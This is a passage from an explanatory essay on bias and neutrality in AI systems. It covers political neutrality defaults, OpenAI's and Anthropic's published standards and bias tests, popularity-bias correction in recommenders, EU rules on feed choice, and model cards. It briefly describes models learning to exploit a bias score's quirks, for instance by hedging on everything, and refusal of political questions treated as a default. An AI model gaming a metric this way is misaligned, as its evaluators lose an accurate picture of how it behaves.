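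| Approximation | Applies to | What it means | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | One answer | The model declines to answer | Users may miss information they need, such as what their rights are |
| Avoidance | One answer | The model gives related facts without answering | The answer can confuse people, and a chosen fact can look like an endorsement |
| Reasonable pluralism | One answer | The model presents all reasonable views | Answers get long, and weak views can look as credible as strong ones |
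| Output transparency | One answer | The model labels a slanted answer as slanted | The slant can still influence the reader |
| Uniform neutrality | One system | The model treats all users and comparable topics alike | Nobody gets an answer suited to their own situation |
| Reflective neutrality | One system | The model mirrors the user's own leaning | Users hear less from the other side |
| System transparency | One system | The developer publishes the model's overall slant | The model can still sway people who know about the slant |
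| Neutrality through diversity | All systems | Models with different slants compete | Users get contradictory answers, and some models may spread misinformation |

Reflective neutrality lets the user set the norm, and the two kinds of transparency are in effect disclosure and documentation. A developer choosing a default is therefore mostly choosing among refusal, avoidance, reasonable pluralism and uniform neutrality. Even these can conflict, since a chatbot that declines every political question is uniform but offers no pluralism.

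Before testing GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and the Chinese model R1, Fisher and colleagues decided how a model should answer each kind of question. It should give a plain answer to questions about how to vote or about rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and a range of views on matters of political opinion. GPT-4o came closest to this standard, giving several viewpoints on 99.3% of the opinion questions. R1 took a side without acknowledging it on 20.8% of them, and Llama 3.3 did so on 8.1%.

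Claude, by contrast, was too balanced by the researchers' standard. Asked about universal rights, it presented several viewpoints 68.8% of the time and avoided the question 16.7% of the time, while GPT-4o gave a plain answer to 64.6% of the same questions. The researchers describe their standard as subjective, and GPT-4o labelled all the answers, including its own. When two people checked a small sample of the labels, the agreement rate was 75%. All four models are also several generations old, so the test is more useful for showing how a default can fail than for ranking today's chatbots.

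### An answer that both sides call fair

Reasonable pluralism does not specify which views an answer should include or how much space to give each. Stray rejects two simpler definitions of neutrality and proposes using a survey to decide which views to include and how much space they get.

One definition is that a model should never change anybody's political views. In an experiment from early 2024 that Stray cites, conversations with several models made people up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, although nobody had told the models to persuade. But a model trained to have no effect on votes would also try to stop people from changing their minds for good reasons, perhaps by hiding information or lying. The other definition is that a model should be objective. This rules out falsehoods, but a writer can mislead people with true statements by omitting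 key facts or picking unusual examples.

Stray's alternative is "maximum equal approval". Researchers show an answer to people on each side of a debate and ask whether it fairly represents their view among others, not whether they like it. The best answer is the one with the highest approval among those that both sides approve of equally. Suppose three draft answers about gun control get these invented results.

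| Draft | Supporters of gun control who call it fair | Opponents who call it fair |
|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 25% |
| B | 55% | 55% |
| C | 80% | 65% |

Under the strict rule, B wins, although both sides think C is fairer. Stray also describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach at the same time. That version would select C, because at least 65% of each side approve of it. That version seems better, since strict equality can leave both sides less satisfied.

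When Huang and colleagues had the public write a constitution for a chatbot, their scoring rule left out any proposal that divided the two groups. Stray's rule can handle divisive questions, because people can agree that an answer represents them fairly while rejecting half of what it contains. But somebody has to decide which groups to survey. Stray thinks it may be practical to consider only three to five, and would choose them by how many people hold a view or how much depends on it, rather than by how good their arguments are. A user who believes the earth is flat might therefore get the best arguments for and against that belief, while most users would just be told that the earth is round.

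On very divisive topics, even the best answer might win only 20% approval from each side, because partisans tend to see careful reporting as biased. Stray illustrates this with three answers from a small Llama model about whether the war in Gaza is a genocide. Stray expects the answer that lists arguments on both sides to do best, but did not survey anyone to check.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written down

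OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document on how the company's models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it contains a small set of hard rules and a larger set of defaults, and users and outside developers can override only the defaults. A model may adjust its tone to fit a conversation without being asked, but it should give up objectivity only when someone explicitly tells it to.

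In the October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) asks models to answer factual questions from reliable evidence. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, models should generally explain the context and the range of views without taking a side. They should present the strongest arguments for each position and give it attention according to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". They should still say clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong. If a user asks for a one-sided essay, they should generally write it.

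Anthropic sets a similar default. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says that Claude should avoid unsolicited political opinions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and represent several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking. On request, it should make the best case for most viewpoints, in terms that their supporters would recognise. Anthropic has also trained Claude on descriptions of the character it wants, including one in which Claude tries to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal.

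These standards apply to Anthropic's own products. Businesses that build on Claude can configure it to reflect their own values, within Anthropic's usage policy. Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), an operator, meaning a company or person who builds a product on Claude, can change or restrict Claude's defaults. The operator decides how far users may change them, but can never give users more freedom than the operator has.

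A business usually has the first right to override the default, and the person reading the answer may not know it has done so. OpenAI's Spec gives the example of a developer who instructs a model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. If a user asks whether the model believes in affirmative action, it should say no and argue against it. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may be unaware of the instruction. It gives ChatGPT users stronger protection. Third parties' customisation of ChatGPT must not introduce biases that undermine users' ability to form informed opinions, and OpenAI promises never to use its own standing instructions to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. OpenAI makes no such promise to a voter who uses a chatbot on a campaign group's website.

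The companies' defaults also show that two reasonable accounts of neutrality can conflict over the same answer. Fisher and colleagues treat refusal as one way to approximate neutrality. OpenAI's Spec calls refusing to discuss a polarising topic "itself a form of agenda", because it implicitly endorses the status quo.

### How the companies test their models

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. The five questions on each topic range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests, while the charged conservative one includes the claim that the country is being invaded. GPT-5 then checks each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying it, stating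 political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than another, and refusing without a valid reason.

Bias scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. Charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones.

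OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses to real users show signs of political bias. But most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If 1% of responses were political, an overall rate of 0.01% could mean that one political response in a hundred was biased.

OpenAI wrote reference answers to illustrate the objectivity its Model Spec asks for, and used them to develop the grading rules. The test therefore measures how far a model is from OpenAI's own idea of a good answer, and even the reference answers don't score zero. Applying the Spec also takes judgement. In a separate project, OpenAI had a model rank answers according to the Spec. OpenAI called the Spec "inherently underspecified" and warned that the result would depend on which model did the ranking. The political test also leaves out web search,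 where models choose their sources. This matters because Khan and colleagues found that most of the larger models they tested favoured left-leaning and centrist news outlets.

Anthropic's test compares a model's answers to two prompts that approach the same issue from opposite sides, such as Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. It contains 1,350 of these pairs on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the two answers are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A pair gets a low score if one answer is three detailed paragraphs and the other is a few bullet points. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%.

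In this comparison, Claude ran with its latest system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The prompt included instructions to behave in the ways Anthropic considers ideal. GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt, and Anthropic acknowledges that such differences can affect the results.

Two model graders can agree and still share the same blind spot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that when the two models disagreed, GPT-5 had sometimes accepted a pair in which one answer said only that the issue was complex and that people disagreed, whereas Claude marked such pairs down for failing to engage with the request.

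*Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models frequently labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models recognised 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. This is a reason to check both companies' grader scores against human judgements from several political groups, though it does not invalidate the scores, because neither company asks its grader to place answers on a left–right scale.

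In March 2026 OpenAI released a broader set of tests, Model Spec Evals, and reported that its newer models follow the Spec better. OpenAI says a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by more recent policies. Such gains show only that models are getting closer to the standard OpenAI wrote.

### Asking the public

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford, put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. They removed the models' names and had 10,007 Americans compare the answers in pairs, which produced 180,126 judgements. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). People saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. However,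 Stanford's business school reports that people saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on only 18 of the 30 questions.

The three tests place the neutral point differently.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Public survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | About 500 questions on 100 topics | 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics | 30 questions |
| Judge | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10,007 Americans |
| Neutral point | Answers that meet OpenAI's Model Spec | Equally good answers to opposing requests | Answers that people see as leaning neither way |

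The survey took place before GPT-5 came out, so OpenAI's poor results in it do not contradict the company's later scores. But the three measures could also give different results for a single model. A model might help liberals and conservatives equally well with their essays and still sound liberal when asked for its view on gun control.

The survey's advantage is that no company defines what counts as neutral. Its weakness is that an accurate answer can look slanted to someone with a false belief. The researchers reply that their questions mostly involve trade-offs between values, which facts cannot resolve, and that members of both parties and independents saw a slant. This reply is convincing for the questions they asked, but much less so for a question about whether a vaccine works. They also say that perceived slant should be only one of several criteria.

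They also found that telling a model to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, particularly among Republicans, who then reported slightly more interest in using the models. The instruction worked partly by making the models express more ambivalence, which is sensible when the question is how to weigh liberty against safety, but would do harm where the evidence clearly favours one answer.

### When balance misleads

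Presenting two sides as equals when one has much better evidence is false balance. Someone who asks whether human activity causes climate change and gets equally long and confident cases for and against will come away with a wrong idea of what scientists have found.

Both companies try to prevent this. Anthropic reserves multiple perspectives for questions without a consensus, and OpenAI tells its models to avoid false neutrality when there is no valid opposing view. But OpenAI's rule for dividing attention refers to both acceptance and evidence and includes no method for combining them. If 40% of the public believed a claim that almost no research supported, the claim would deserve a lot of attention based on acceptance but very little based on evidence.

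Anthropic's test could even reward false balance. Some of its prompts ask what research backs up a position, or ask the model to evaluate the evidence for it. If one side has ten good studies and the other has two weak ones, honest answers will differ in the strength of their evidence, but the grader looks for similar strength. A developer who trained a model to raise this score would teach it to pad the weaker case or cut the stronger one. One solution is to use paired prompts only for disputes about values, but many political questions mix values with facts. For example, a single question about taxing the wealthy raises both whether higher taxes discourage investment, which is a matter for research, and whether those taxes are fair, which is not.

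A neutral default also needs a boundary between open and settled moral questions. OpenAI's models take no side on euthanasia but condemn slavery, and very few people would object to either choice. Its Spec concedes that neutrality may be controversial because some people regard the thing in question as plainly wrong. Someone who believes that abortion is murder, or that banning it violates a fundamental right, will not see a balanced answer as neutral. OpenAI has to decide where the boundary lies, and that decision is itself a contested standard.

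### Neutral in which country?

An answer that is politically centrist in the United States may be well off-centre elsewhere. Anthropic's test concentrated on American debates, and the public survey covered only Americans. OpenAI began with American English and says early results suggest that its five kinds of fault are consistent across regions. But people in two countries could agree that one-sided coverage is a fault and still disagree about which sides a fair answer must cover.

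Stray cites research in which models gave different answers about which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to when asked in Armenian and in Azerbaijani. Uniform neutrality would require the same answer in both languages. That seems right for a factual question, but it may be hard to find a wording that both populations would call fair. Governments also have their own ideas of neutrality. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), a US order against political bias in chatbots defines that bias partly by the government's own positions.

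Choosing a default means choosing a standard, and the choice affects many people because users often leave defaults alone. Hall writes in *AI's Political Architecture* that until better tools exist, technology executives are effectively deciding the ideological direction of AI models. Being able to override a default makes the choice less important for people who do so, but it does not make the choice neutral.

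### Neutrality by degrees

Defenders of defaults can accept all this and still argue that a starting point need not be perfectly neutral to be better than the alternatives. Fisher and colleagues build their proposals on the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". Suppose one answer about gun control gives three paragraphs to supporters and one line to opponents, while another gives each side two good paragraphs. The second answer would probably do better under OpenAI's rules, on Anthropic's pairs and in a survey of the public. People can agree that it is more neutral without agreeing on what a perfectly neutral answer would be.

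This reply is persuasive for gross slants but helps little with small ones. Suppose one model refuses a question and another lists four viewpoints. The list fits OpenAI's Spec better, but someone who fears that any answer will influence voters may prefer the refusal. People cannot rank the two by degree of bias until they agree on what they are measuring.

Dai and Xiao think developers should keep several conflicting measures and decide how much deviation from each is acceptable. They cite a study of 18 real data sets in which many models came close to satisfying fairness criteria that no model can satisfy exactly. They also warn that a model trained on one score tends to exploit that score's quirks. For example, a model trained only to look neutral to the public might learn to hedge on everything, which testing whether it answers factual questions plainly would reveal. Someone still has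 to set the tolerances, but people who disagree about the ideal answer may find it easier to agree on which answers are unacceptable.

This default works best for text, because a few paragraphs can represent several views. When a model draws one nurse or buys one jacket, it can produce only one option, so the developer again needs a target distribution.

The right to override also helps less in these cases, because the people harmed by a default are often not the ones using the model. A conservative who finds a chatbot too liberal can tell it to argue the other side, but a researcher whose paper a model never cites depends on the people asking for references to change their settings.

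## The case for letting users set the norm

A user-set norm is a target that the user either states or reveals through past choices. A music service, for example, can recommend more hits to people who like them and fewer to people who don't, rather than look for one mix of hits and obscure songs that suits everybody. People who would never agree on a common standard can each have their own, and the developer no longer has to defend one mix to all of them. The idea fits matters of taste best, since a listener usually knows better than a developer what she enjoys.

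Much of the technical work is on recommender systems, the programs that choose songs, films or products for each user. These systems learn from what people have played or bought, so they often favour items that are already popular, which makes those items even more popular.

### Three definitions of popularity bias

Researchers agree that popularity bias means recommending popular items too much but disagree about what counts as too much. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing measures of the bias into three groups.

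Some metrics capture overall popularity, calculated as the average number of times people have chosen each item the system recommends. Others capture concentration, or how unevenly the system spreads its recommendations over the catalogue. Coverage, for instance, is the share of the catalogue that the system ever recommends, and the Gini index is 0 if every item appears equally often and close to 1 if a few items take nearly all the places. The rest capture mismatch, the difference in popularity between what a user gets and what that user has chosen before. Under this definition, recommending only hits to a listener who plays only hits is not bias.

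A small invented example shows how the definitions conflict. A service has three hits with 1,000 plays each and many obscure songs with 10 plays each. Ana and Cara have played only hits, and Ben has played only obscure songs. Each gets two recommendations.

| What the service recommends | Average plays per recommendation | Different songs recommended | Recommendations that don't fit the listener's history |
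|---|---|---|---|
| One hit and one obscure song each, with no repeats | 505 | 6 | 3 of 6 |
| The same two obscure songs for everyone | 10 | 2 | 4 of 6 |
| Only the kind of song each listener usually plays | 670 | 5 | 0 of 6 |

Each row is best by one definition. Moving from the first row to the second would sharply reduce overall popularity but worsen both concentration and mismatch. Moving from the first row to the third would remove the mismatch and increase overall popularity. It would also increase concentration, because Ana and Cara need four hits between them and the service has only three.

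### How SPREE matches each user

Schirmer and colleagues, working at Amazon Music, chose to reduce mismatch, partly for a practical reason. Small artists have little power to make a platform change its recommendations, but platforms care about their users' experience.

Comparing averages would be a crude way to measure mismatch, because someone who loves both chart hits and very obscure songs can have the same average as someone who likes moderately popular ones. So the researchers compare the whole range. Suppose they rank a listener's recommendations by popularity, and the middle one has 500 plays. If the recommendations fit her taste, about half the songs in her history should have 500 plays or fewer. If 80% do, the recommendations are too popular for her. The researchers repeat this comparison at several levels of popularity and combine the results into a popularity calibration error:

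PCE = (1/m) · Σ (r_j − h_j)²

Here r_j is the share of her recommendations at or below popularity level j, h_j is the share of her history at or below the same level, and m is the number of levels. An error of zero means the two shares match at every level.

SPREE corrects a recommender by changing its activations while it runs, so the recommender needs no retraining. It was tested on SASRec, which reads a user's history as a sequence, turns it into a list of numbers, and recommends the items whose own numbers fit that list best.

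To find out how the model represents popularity, the researchers invent some users who have chosen only very popular items and others who have chosen only very unpopular ones. They run both sets of histories through the model and average the activations for each set. Subtracting the popular average from the unpopular one gives a direction, v, that points from popular items toward obscure ones. They do this at many places in the network and keep the one where a simple classifier best tells the two sets apart, usually the end of the last layer.

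The next step is to estimate how far each user's recommendations are off, and in which direction. The researchers take the share of the user's history that is less popular than the middle recommendation and subtract 0.5. The listener above would have an error of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Someone with a share of 40% would have an error of −0.1, meaning that the recommendations are too obscure. A small regression model, f, learns to predict this error from the user's activations, x. SPREE then shifts the activations:

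x* = x + λ · f(x) · v

The number λ sets the strength of the correction, which is zero when the predicted error is zero. If λ is 4, a predicted error of 0.3 moves the activations 1.2 units toward obscure items, and a predicted error of −0.1 moves them 0.4 units toward popular ones.

Schirmer and colleagues tested SPREE on visits to places in Tokyo, two collections of film ratings, and beer reviews. They also tested a version that omits f and so pushes every user equally toward obscure items. For each version, the table shows the strongest setting that reduced accuracy by no more than 10%. Accuracy here depends on how high the system ranks the item the user chose next.

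| Data | Mismatch, SPREE | Mismatch, same push for all | Overall popularity, SPREE | Overall popularity, same push for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo visits | −4% | +143% | +1% | −22% |
| Films, smaller set | −16% | +106% | 0% | −7% |
| Films, larger set | −9% | −10% | 0% | −1% |
| Beer | −9% | Worse | +4% | −1% |

(The popularity figures are changes in the average logarithm of popularity.)

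SPREE reduced the mismatch in every case, but most of it remained. It lost little accuracy on the Tokyo data and the smaller film set, and gained slightly for beer. Part of the remaining mismatch arises because the recommender recommends items within too narrow a range of popularity. SPREE can make a user's recommendations more or less popular as a whole, but it isn't designed to widen that range.

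Surprisingly, on the film and beer data, the uncorrected recommender mostly gave people items less popular than the ones they had chosen themselves. Matching the average user's choices would therefore mean recommending more popular items. Someone who defines popularity bias as the overall popularity of recommendations would instead make the same recommender suggest less popular items.

### The same push for everyone

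*From Insight to Intervention* (Ahmadov and Mansoury, 2026) presents PopSteer, a method that pushes a recommender toward unpopular items. It adds a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the recommender's activations using many artificial neurons, only a few of which are active at once, so each neuron tends to represent a single feature. The researchers invent users with extreme tastes, as Schirmer and colleagues do, and find the neurons that respond most differently to popular and unpopular items. They then turn down the neurons linked to popular items and turn up those linked to unpopular ones. How far they adjust a neuron depends on how strongly it encodes popularity, not on who the user is, so a fan of blockbusters gets the same push toward obscure films as everyone else.

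Ahmadov and Mansoury judge the result by how evenly recommendations are spread across films. On the smaller set of film ratings, PopSteer recommended 57% of the films at least five times, with a Gini index of 0.66 (lower is more even). Two control versions, one that added random noise and one that adjusted randomly chosen neurons, recommended 47 to 48% of the films that often, with a Gini index of about 0.74 to 0.75. Each version was allowed to lose up to 10% of its ranking accuracy.

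When Schirmer and colleagues tested PopSteer, it increased the mismatch between users and their recommendations. The two teams' results are compatible because each method did well by its own team's definition.

### Stating the proportions

SPREE infers the norm from behaviour, but users can also state one. *Fair Diffusion* (2023) introduced an early way to tell an image generator what proportions to show, such as equal numbers of male and female firefighters. The paper acknowledges that the method can itself introduce a bias relative to real-world distributions, and presents this as a way to promote fairness.

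Later methods also let users choose the target distribution. *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (Shen, Du and colleagues, 2023) trains an image generator toward what it calls a user-defined distribution. To show that the split need not be equal, the paper targets an age split of 75% young and 25% old while also reducing gender and racial bias. *FairGen* (2025) can maintain any target distribution, and its ethics statement says that defining a fair one is out of scope.

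The word "user" can be misleading. If a method requires training, the user who defines the distribution is whoever trains the model, normally a company. Someone who types a request into the finished product gets the company's choice. Fair Diffusion instead works while the model generates a picture, so a developer could give each person their own control.

Anyone can state a norm in a prompt to a language model, but the experiments by Jiang, Jinadu and their colleagues suggest that a control for setting it must use something stronger than an instruction.

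### Controls that people already have

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires one kind of user control. Under Article 38, online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer a version of each recommender that does not use profiling, which roughly means analysing personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. On Instagram, this could be a feed of posts from accounts the user follows, newest first.

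Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets people refuse a norm inferred from their behaviour, but it doesn't let them set a different one. The General Court of the European Union observed in *Amazon EU Sàrl v Commission* (2025) that the article does not limit how a platform presents products in the version without profiling. A list of bestsellers would apparently comply, although it would show everyone the same popular products.

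A Dutch court has ruled on how easy the choice has to be. In September 2025 the digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta, arguing that the feed without profiling was hard to find on Facebook and Instagram, and that the apps went back to the profiled feed whenever users reopened them or moved between sections. The District Court of Amsterdam agreed on 2 October. As Fabbri (2026) explains in *Ineffective by design*, the court held that having to choose repeatedly "leads to choice fatigue" and infringes users' autonomy. It ordered Meta to preserve each Dutch user's choice and make the option easy to reach, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million.

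Meta won a suspension until the end of 2025 and said it made the changes on 6 January 2026, although about 4% of users would not see them until mid-March. On appeal, Meta argued mainly that the matter was not urgent. It withdrew its challenge to the finding that it had broken the law, saying it would contest that finding in separate proceedings. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's judgment of 10 March, *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), upheld the orders and raised the maximum penalty to €10 million. Meta then took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. In August, Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) reported that Meta appeared to comply with all the orders, though the two sides were still discussing whether it had done so on time.

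Bits of Freedom had also complained that users who chose the feed without profiling lost useful functions in the apps. The courts did not decide this point because the group had not attached a specific claim to it. A platform might therefore respect a user's choice and still make that choice unattractive.

Google offers a narrower control, Preferred Sources, which lets people pick the news outlets and websites they want to see more often. It began in the Top Stories box of search results. In May 2026 Google extended it to AI-written answers, where links from a user's chosen sources carry a label, according to Google's *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content*. In the same announcement, Google extended a "Highly Cited" badge for articles that many other stories have cited, so readers may see their own preferences alongside a measure of popularity. In August, Loew (2026)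 announced in *Personalize the content you see on Search, Discover, and News* that people would soon be able to tell Google's Discover feed in their own words what they wanted more or less of.

The social network Bluesky goes further and lets users choose the standard itself, not just switch off the platform's. Anyone can build a feed with its own selection rules, and other people can subscribe to it. Building one used to require programming. The Next Web's *Bluesky’s new Attie app uses AI to give you full control* (2026) reported that in March 2026 members of the Bluesky team presented Attie, an app that uses Anthropic's Claude to build feeds for people who can't program.

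### Is past behaviour a preference?

SPREE treats a user's history as a record of what the user likes. But people choose mostly from what they see, and earlier recommendations influenced what they saw. A listener might enjoy hits and obscure songs equally but use a service that fills 80% of her recommendations with hits. If she plays whatever comes up, hits will make up 80% of her history. A system that matches her history will keep recommending 80% hits, with a calibration error of zero. Her data would look the same as those of someone who prefers hits. So the finding that film and beer users chose more popular items than the recommender offered may mean that they like popular things, or that they had little chance to discover others.

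Someone's behaviour may also conflict with what they would say they want. In November 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's main feed breaches the Digital Services Act. The Commission is concerned that the more someone interacts with a type of video, the more videos like it the feed recommends, even when they are about sadness or body image (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). TikTok disputes the finding, according to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026). A person might watch weight-loss videos every night and still say they would like to see fewer. Developers who promise that a system will follow the user have to decide whether it should go by what the person watches or what they say.

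A service could reduce the influence of its earlier recommendations by giving each listener a random mix of songs for a few weeks and seeing which ones she skips. Radio and friends would still influence her, but most people would accept that as part of how anyone acquires a taste.

Another solution is to ask people what they want, but answering takes work. Adam Wiggins, who built his own Bluesky feed, writes that maintaining filters by hand was too much effort because his interests kept changing. He wanted a feed that learned from how he used it, which brings back the problem of inferring preferences from behaviour.

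A sensible compromise is to infer users' preferences when they haven't stated any, and to let an explicit choice override the inference. The Dutch court reasoned similarly about Meta's apps, which had restored profiling when users moved between sections. It held that moving around an app is not a deliberate decision to return to a profiled feed.

### What the user's wish leaves out

Even a perfect record of what a listener wants leaves out the interests of artists. Schirmer and colleagues point out that artists' pay usually depends on how much people listen to them, and that biased recommendations can reinforce the under-representation of women in music. They expect that serving users better will also benefit artists. Their results offer little support for this, because SPREE left overall popularity roughly constant, an effect they call a "zero-sum adjustment". It recommended popular items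 more often to some users and less often to others. Some little-known artists might still gain by reaching listeners who are more likely to enjoy their music, but the experiments did not measure how recommendations were spread across artists.

Defenders of user choice can reply that nobody is obliged to listen to a musician. Singh and Joachims accept this argument for library books but not for job applicants. It is convincing when one person picks songs for the evening, but less so when a platform directs the attention of millions. Citation is also difficult, because a little-known author whose idea a student uses has a claim to be cited even if the student prefers references to famous papers.

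Amazon, by contrast, invoked the interests of third parties to argue against giving users a choice. It told the EU's General Court that a version without profiling would stop it from showing customers the most relevant products and would make it harder for independent sellers to promote theirs. The court accepted that Article 38 restricts Amazon's own freedom of expression, but held that lawmakers could justify this as consumer protection. It also said that Amazon had not explained how the rule would restrict sellers. The judgment therefore shows that EU law can require platforms to offer this choice, but leaves largely open what platforms owe to sellers.

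A better reply to the objection is bounded choice, in which a developer or a law sets limits and the user decides everything within them. A music service could reserve two of every 20 recommendations for new artists in genres the listener enjoys, and let her set the mix for the other 18. Preferred Sources already has a different kind of limit. According to Google's *How to select your preferred sources in Top Stories in Search*, a chosen outlet appears more often only when it has published something fresh and relevant to the search. This limit protects readers from irrelevant articles but doesn't help small publishers that few readers have chosen.

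Somebody still has to decide how many places to reserve, and people will disagree about that as they do about any other target. But this disagreement matters less, because if some people want to reserve one place and others want five, the listener controls at least 15 of the 20 either way.

### When the user's norm is discriminatory

A tool that lets users set any target will also let them set bad ones. Someone could ask an image generator to show only men as engineers. The images might be for a film set in a Victorian factory or for a campaign to keep women out of engineering, and the proportions alone don't show which.

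A norm inferred from past choices can be discriminatory even if nobody states it. If a manager has mostly interviewed men, a recruitment tool that matches the manager's history will recommend mostly men, and a measure of mismatch between the recommendations and the history will show no bias. Ahmadov and Mansoury suggest that researchers could use their technique to find and adjust the neurons behind gender bias in recommendations. Applying the same adjustment for every manager would be an advantage here because it would work against the habit, while a method like SPREE, if it matched the gender of past choices, would preserve it.

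Letting users set the norm within limits works in the clearest cases. Users have the most authority when the consequences fall mainly on them, so a listener can reasonably choose to hear only male singers. Employers may not choose staff by sex in most circumstances, so a recruitment tool should not let them.

Shopping lies between the two. Nobody can stop a customer from privately passing over sellers with foreign-sounding names. But if a shopping agent learned this preference and applied it for a million customers, those sellers would lose much of their market. The company running the agent would have to decide whether to follow the preference, and it could not justify doing so to the sellers just by saying its customers wanted it.

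## The case for disclosing or documenting the bias and leaving it in place

A company whose shopping agent favours certain shops can also leave the preference alone and tell people about it. It can disclose the preference to each shopper, for example by warning under each recommendation that the agent picks Walmart more often than other shops with equally suitable products. Or it can document the preference in a public record of scores for 50 shops, with an explanation of how it calculated them.

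A company can disclose the bias without documenting it, and vice versa. It might warn shoppers about the preference without telling them how strong it is, or publish a thorough report that no shopper opens. When people disagree about how often the agent should pick Walmart, the main attraction of both options is that the company doesn't have to decide.

### Allowing for a known bias

If people know about a bias and it stays the same, they can allow for it. Someone whose bathroom scales read two kilos too high can subtract two kilos.

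The same reasoning works for the invented topic with 100 suitable papers, 10 of them famous. Suppose a published record shows that a model finds 90% of the famous papers on a topic and 30% of the others. A librarian asks for everything relevant and gets 36 papers, 9 famous and 27 not. Dividing each count by its rate gives

9 / 0.9 = 10 famous papers and 27 / 0.3 = 90 others.

She now knows that famous papers make up about 10% of the literature, not 25% as in the model's list, and that she still has about 63 lesser-known papers to look for. But the record doesn't identify those papers, so although it improves her picture of the field, it doesn't get their authors cited.

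Correcting the model can make it harder for the librarian to estimate how many papers exist. Suppose the developer quietly changes it to find 60% of both famous and lesser-known papers, so she gets 6 famous papers and 54 lesser-known ones. If she still uses the old rate of 30% for lesser-known papers, she will estimate that there are 180 of them, twice the true number. The correction also reflects the developer's view of how much attention obscure papers deserve, and she can't see that view in the list. This is a good argument against secret corrections but a weaker one against open corrections, because if the developer publishes the new rates and the reason for the change, the librarian can adjust her estimate and see the developer's view.

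Corrections can also have side effects, as Google found with Gemini's pictures of people. *LLM Bias*, a piece of UK government guidance, warns that aggressive debiasing can make a model less helpful on legitimate requests, and that without rigorous testing a team cannot know whether it has reduced a bias or just made it less visible. For example, when Jinadu and colleagues told models to ignore prestige, the models mostly just stopped mentioning it.

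Correcting a bias can also make it harder to study. A sociologist who wants to know whether language models strengthen the Matthew effect learns little from a model that its developer has adjusted to cite obscure papers. But the developer could keep a copy of the uncorrected model for researchers to test, so this isn't a reason to give everyone the biased model.

Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI biases as asymmetries*, argue that many biases in AI are harmless, some are useful, and whether a bias is harmful often depends on the purpose. Their example is American loan records going back to 1931, when lenders discriminated against women and non-white borrowers. The records are fine for describing the past but may be unfair for predicting who will repay a loan today. A developer who doesn't know how people will use the data can't decide in advance whether the bias is acceptable, but can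 describe it so that users can judge. But Waters and Honenberger call it generally unacceptable to train a face recognition system mostly on white faces, and recommend using more representative data or limiting the conclusions to the groups the data represent.

The librarian's calculation also depends on the bias being stable, and the evidence on that is mixed. All 12 models that Song and colleagues tested favoured Walmart, but they varied on Amazon and eBay. The training that Jiang and colleagues used changed the gender of workers in direct answers but not in stories. A measured rate may therefore hold for only one version of a model and one kind of request, and developers often replace their models.

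### Model cards and system cards

The best-known format for documentation is the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). It is a short document that developers publish with a trained model. It covers

- who made the model, when, and which version it is
- what the model is for, and which uses are out of scope
- the factors that might change its performance, such as the groups of people it will encounter
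- the metrics and decision thresholds, with the reasons for choosing them
- the data used for testing and training
- the results, broken down by each factor and by combinations of factors
- ethical considerations, warnings and recommendations.

Breaking accuracy down by group is important because an average can hide a large gap. Suppose a face recognition program is right 98% of the time for people with lighter skin and 68% for people with darker skin. If 90% of the test photographs show people with lighter skin, the overall accuracy is 95%.

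AI companies now publish longer documents called system cards, which also cover the safeguards around a model. In 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic used them to report scores on BBQ, the stereotype test that Huang and colleagues ran. Each BBQ question has an agreed right answer, so the scores are easy to publish and compare. But a good score doesn't show which papers, shops or newspapers a model favours.

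### Explaining a ranking without measuring it

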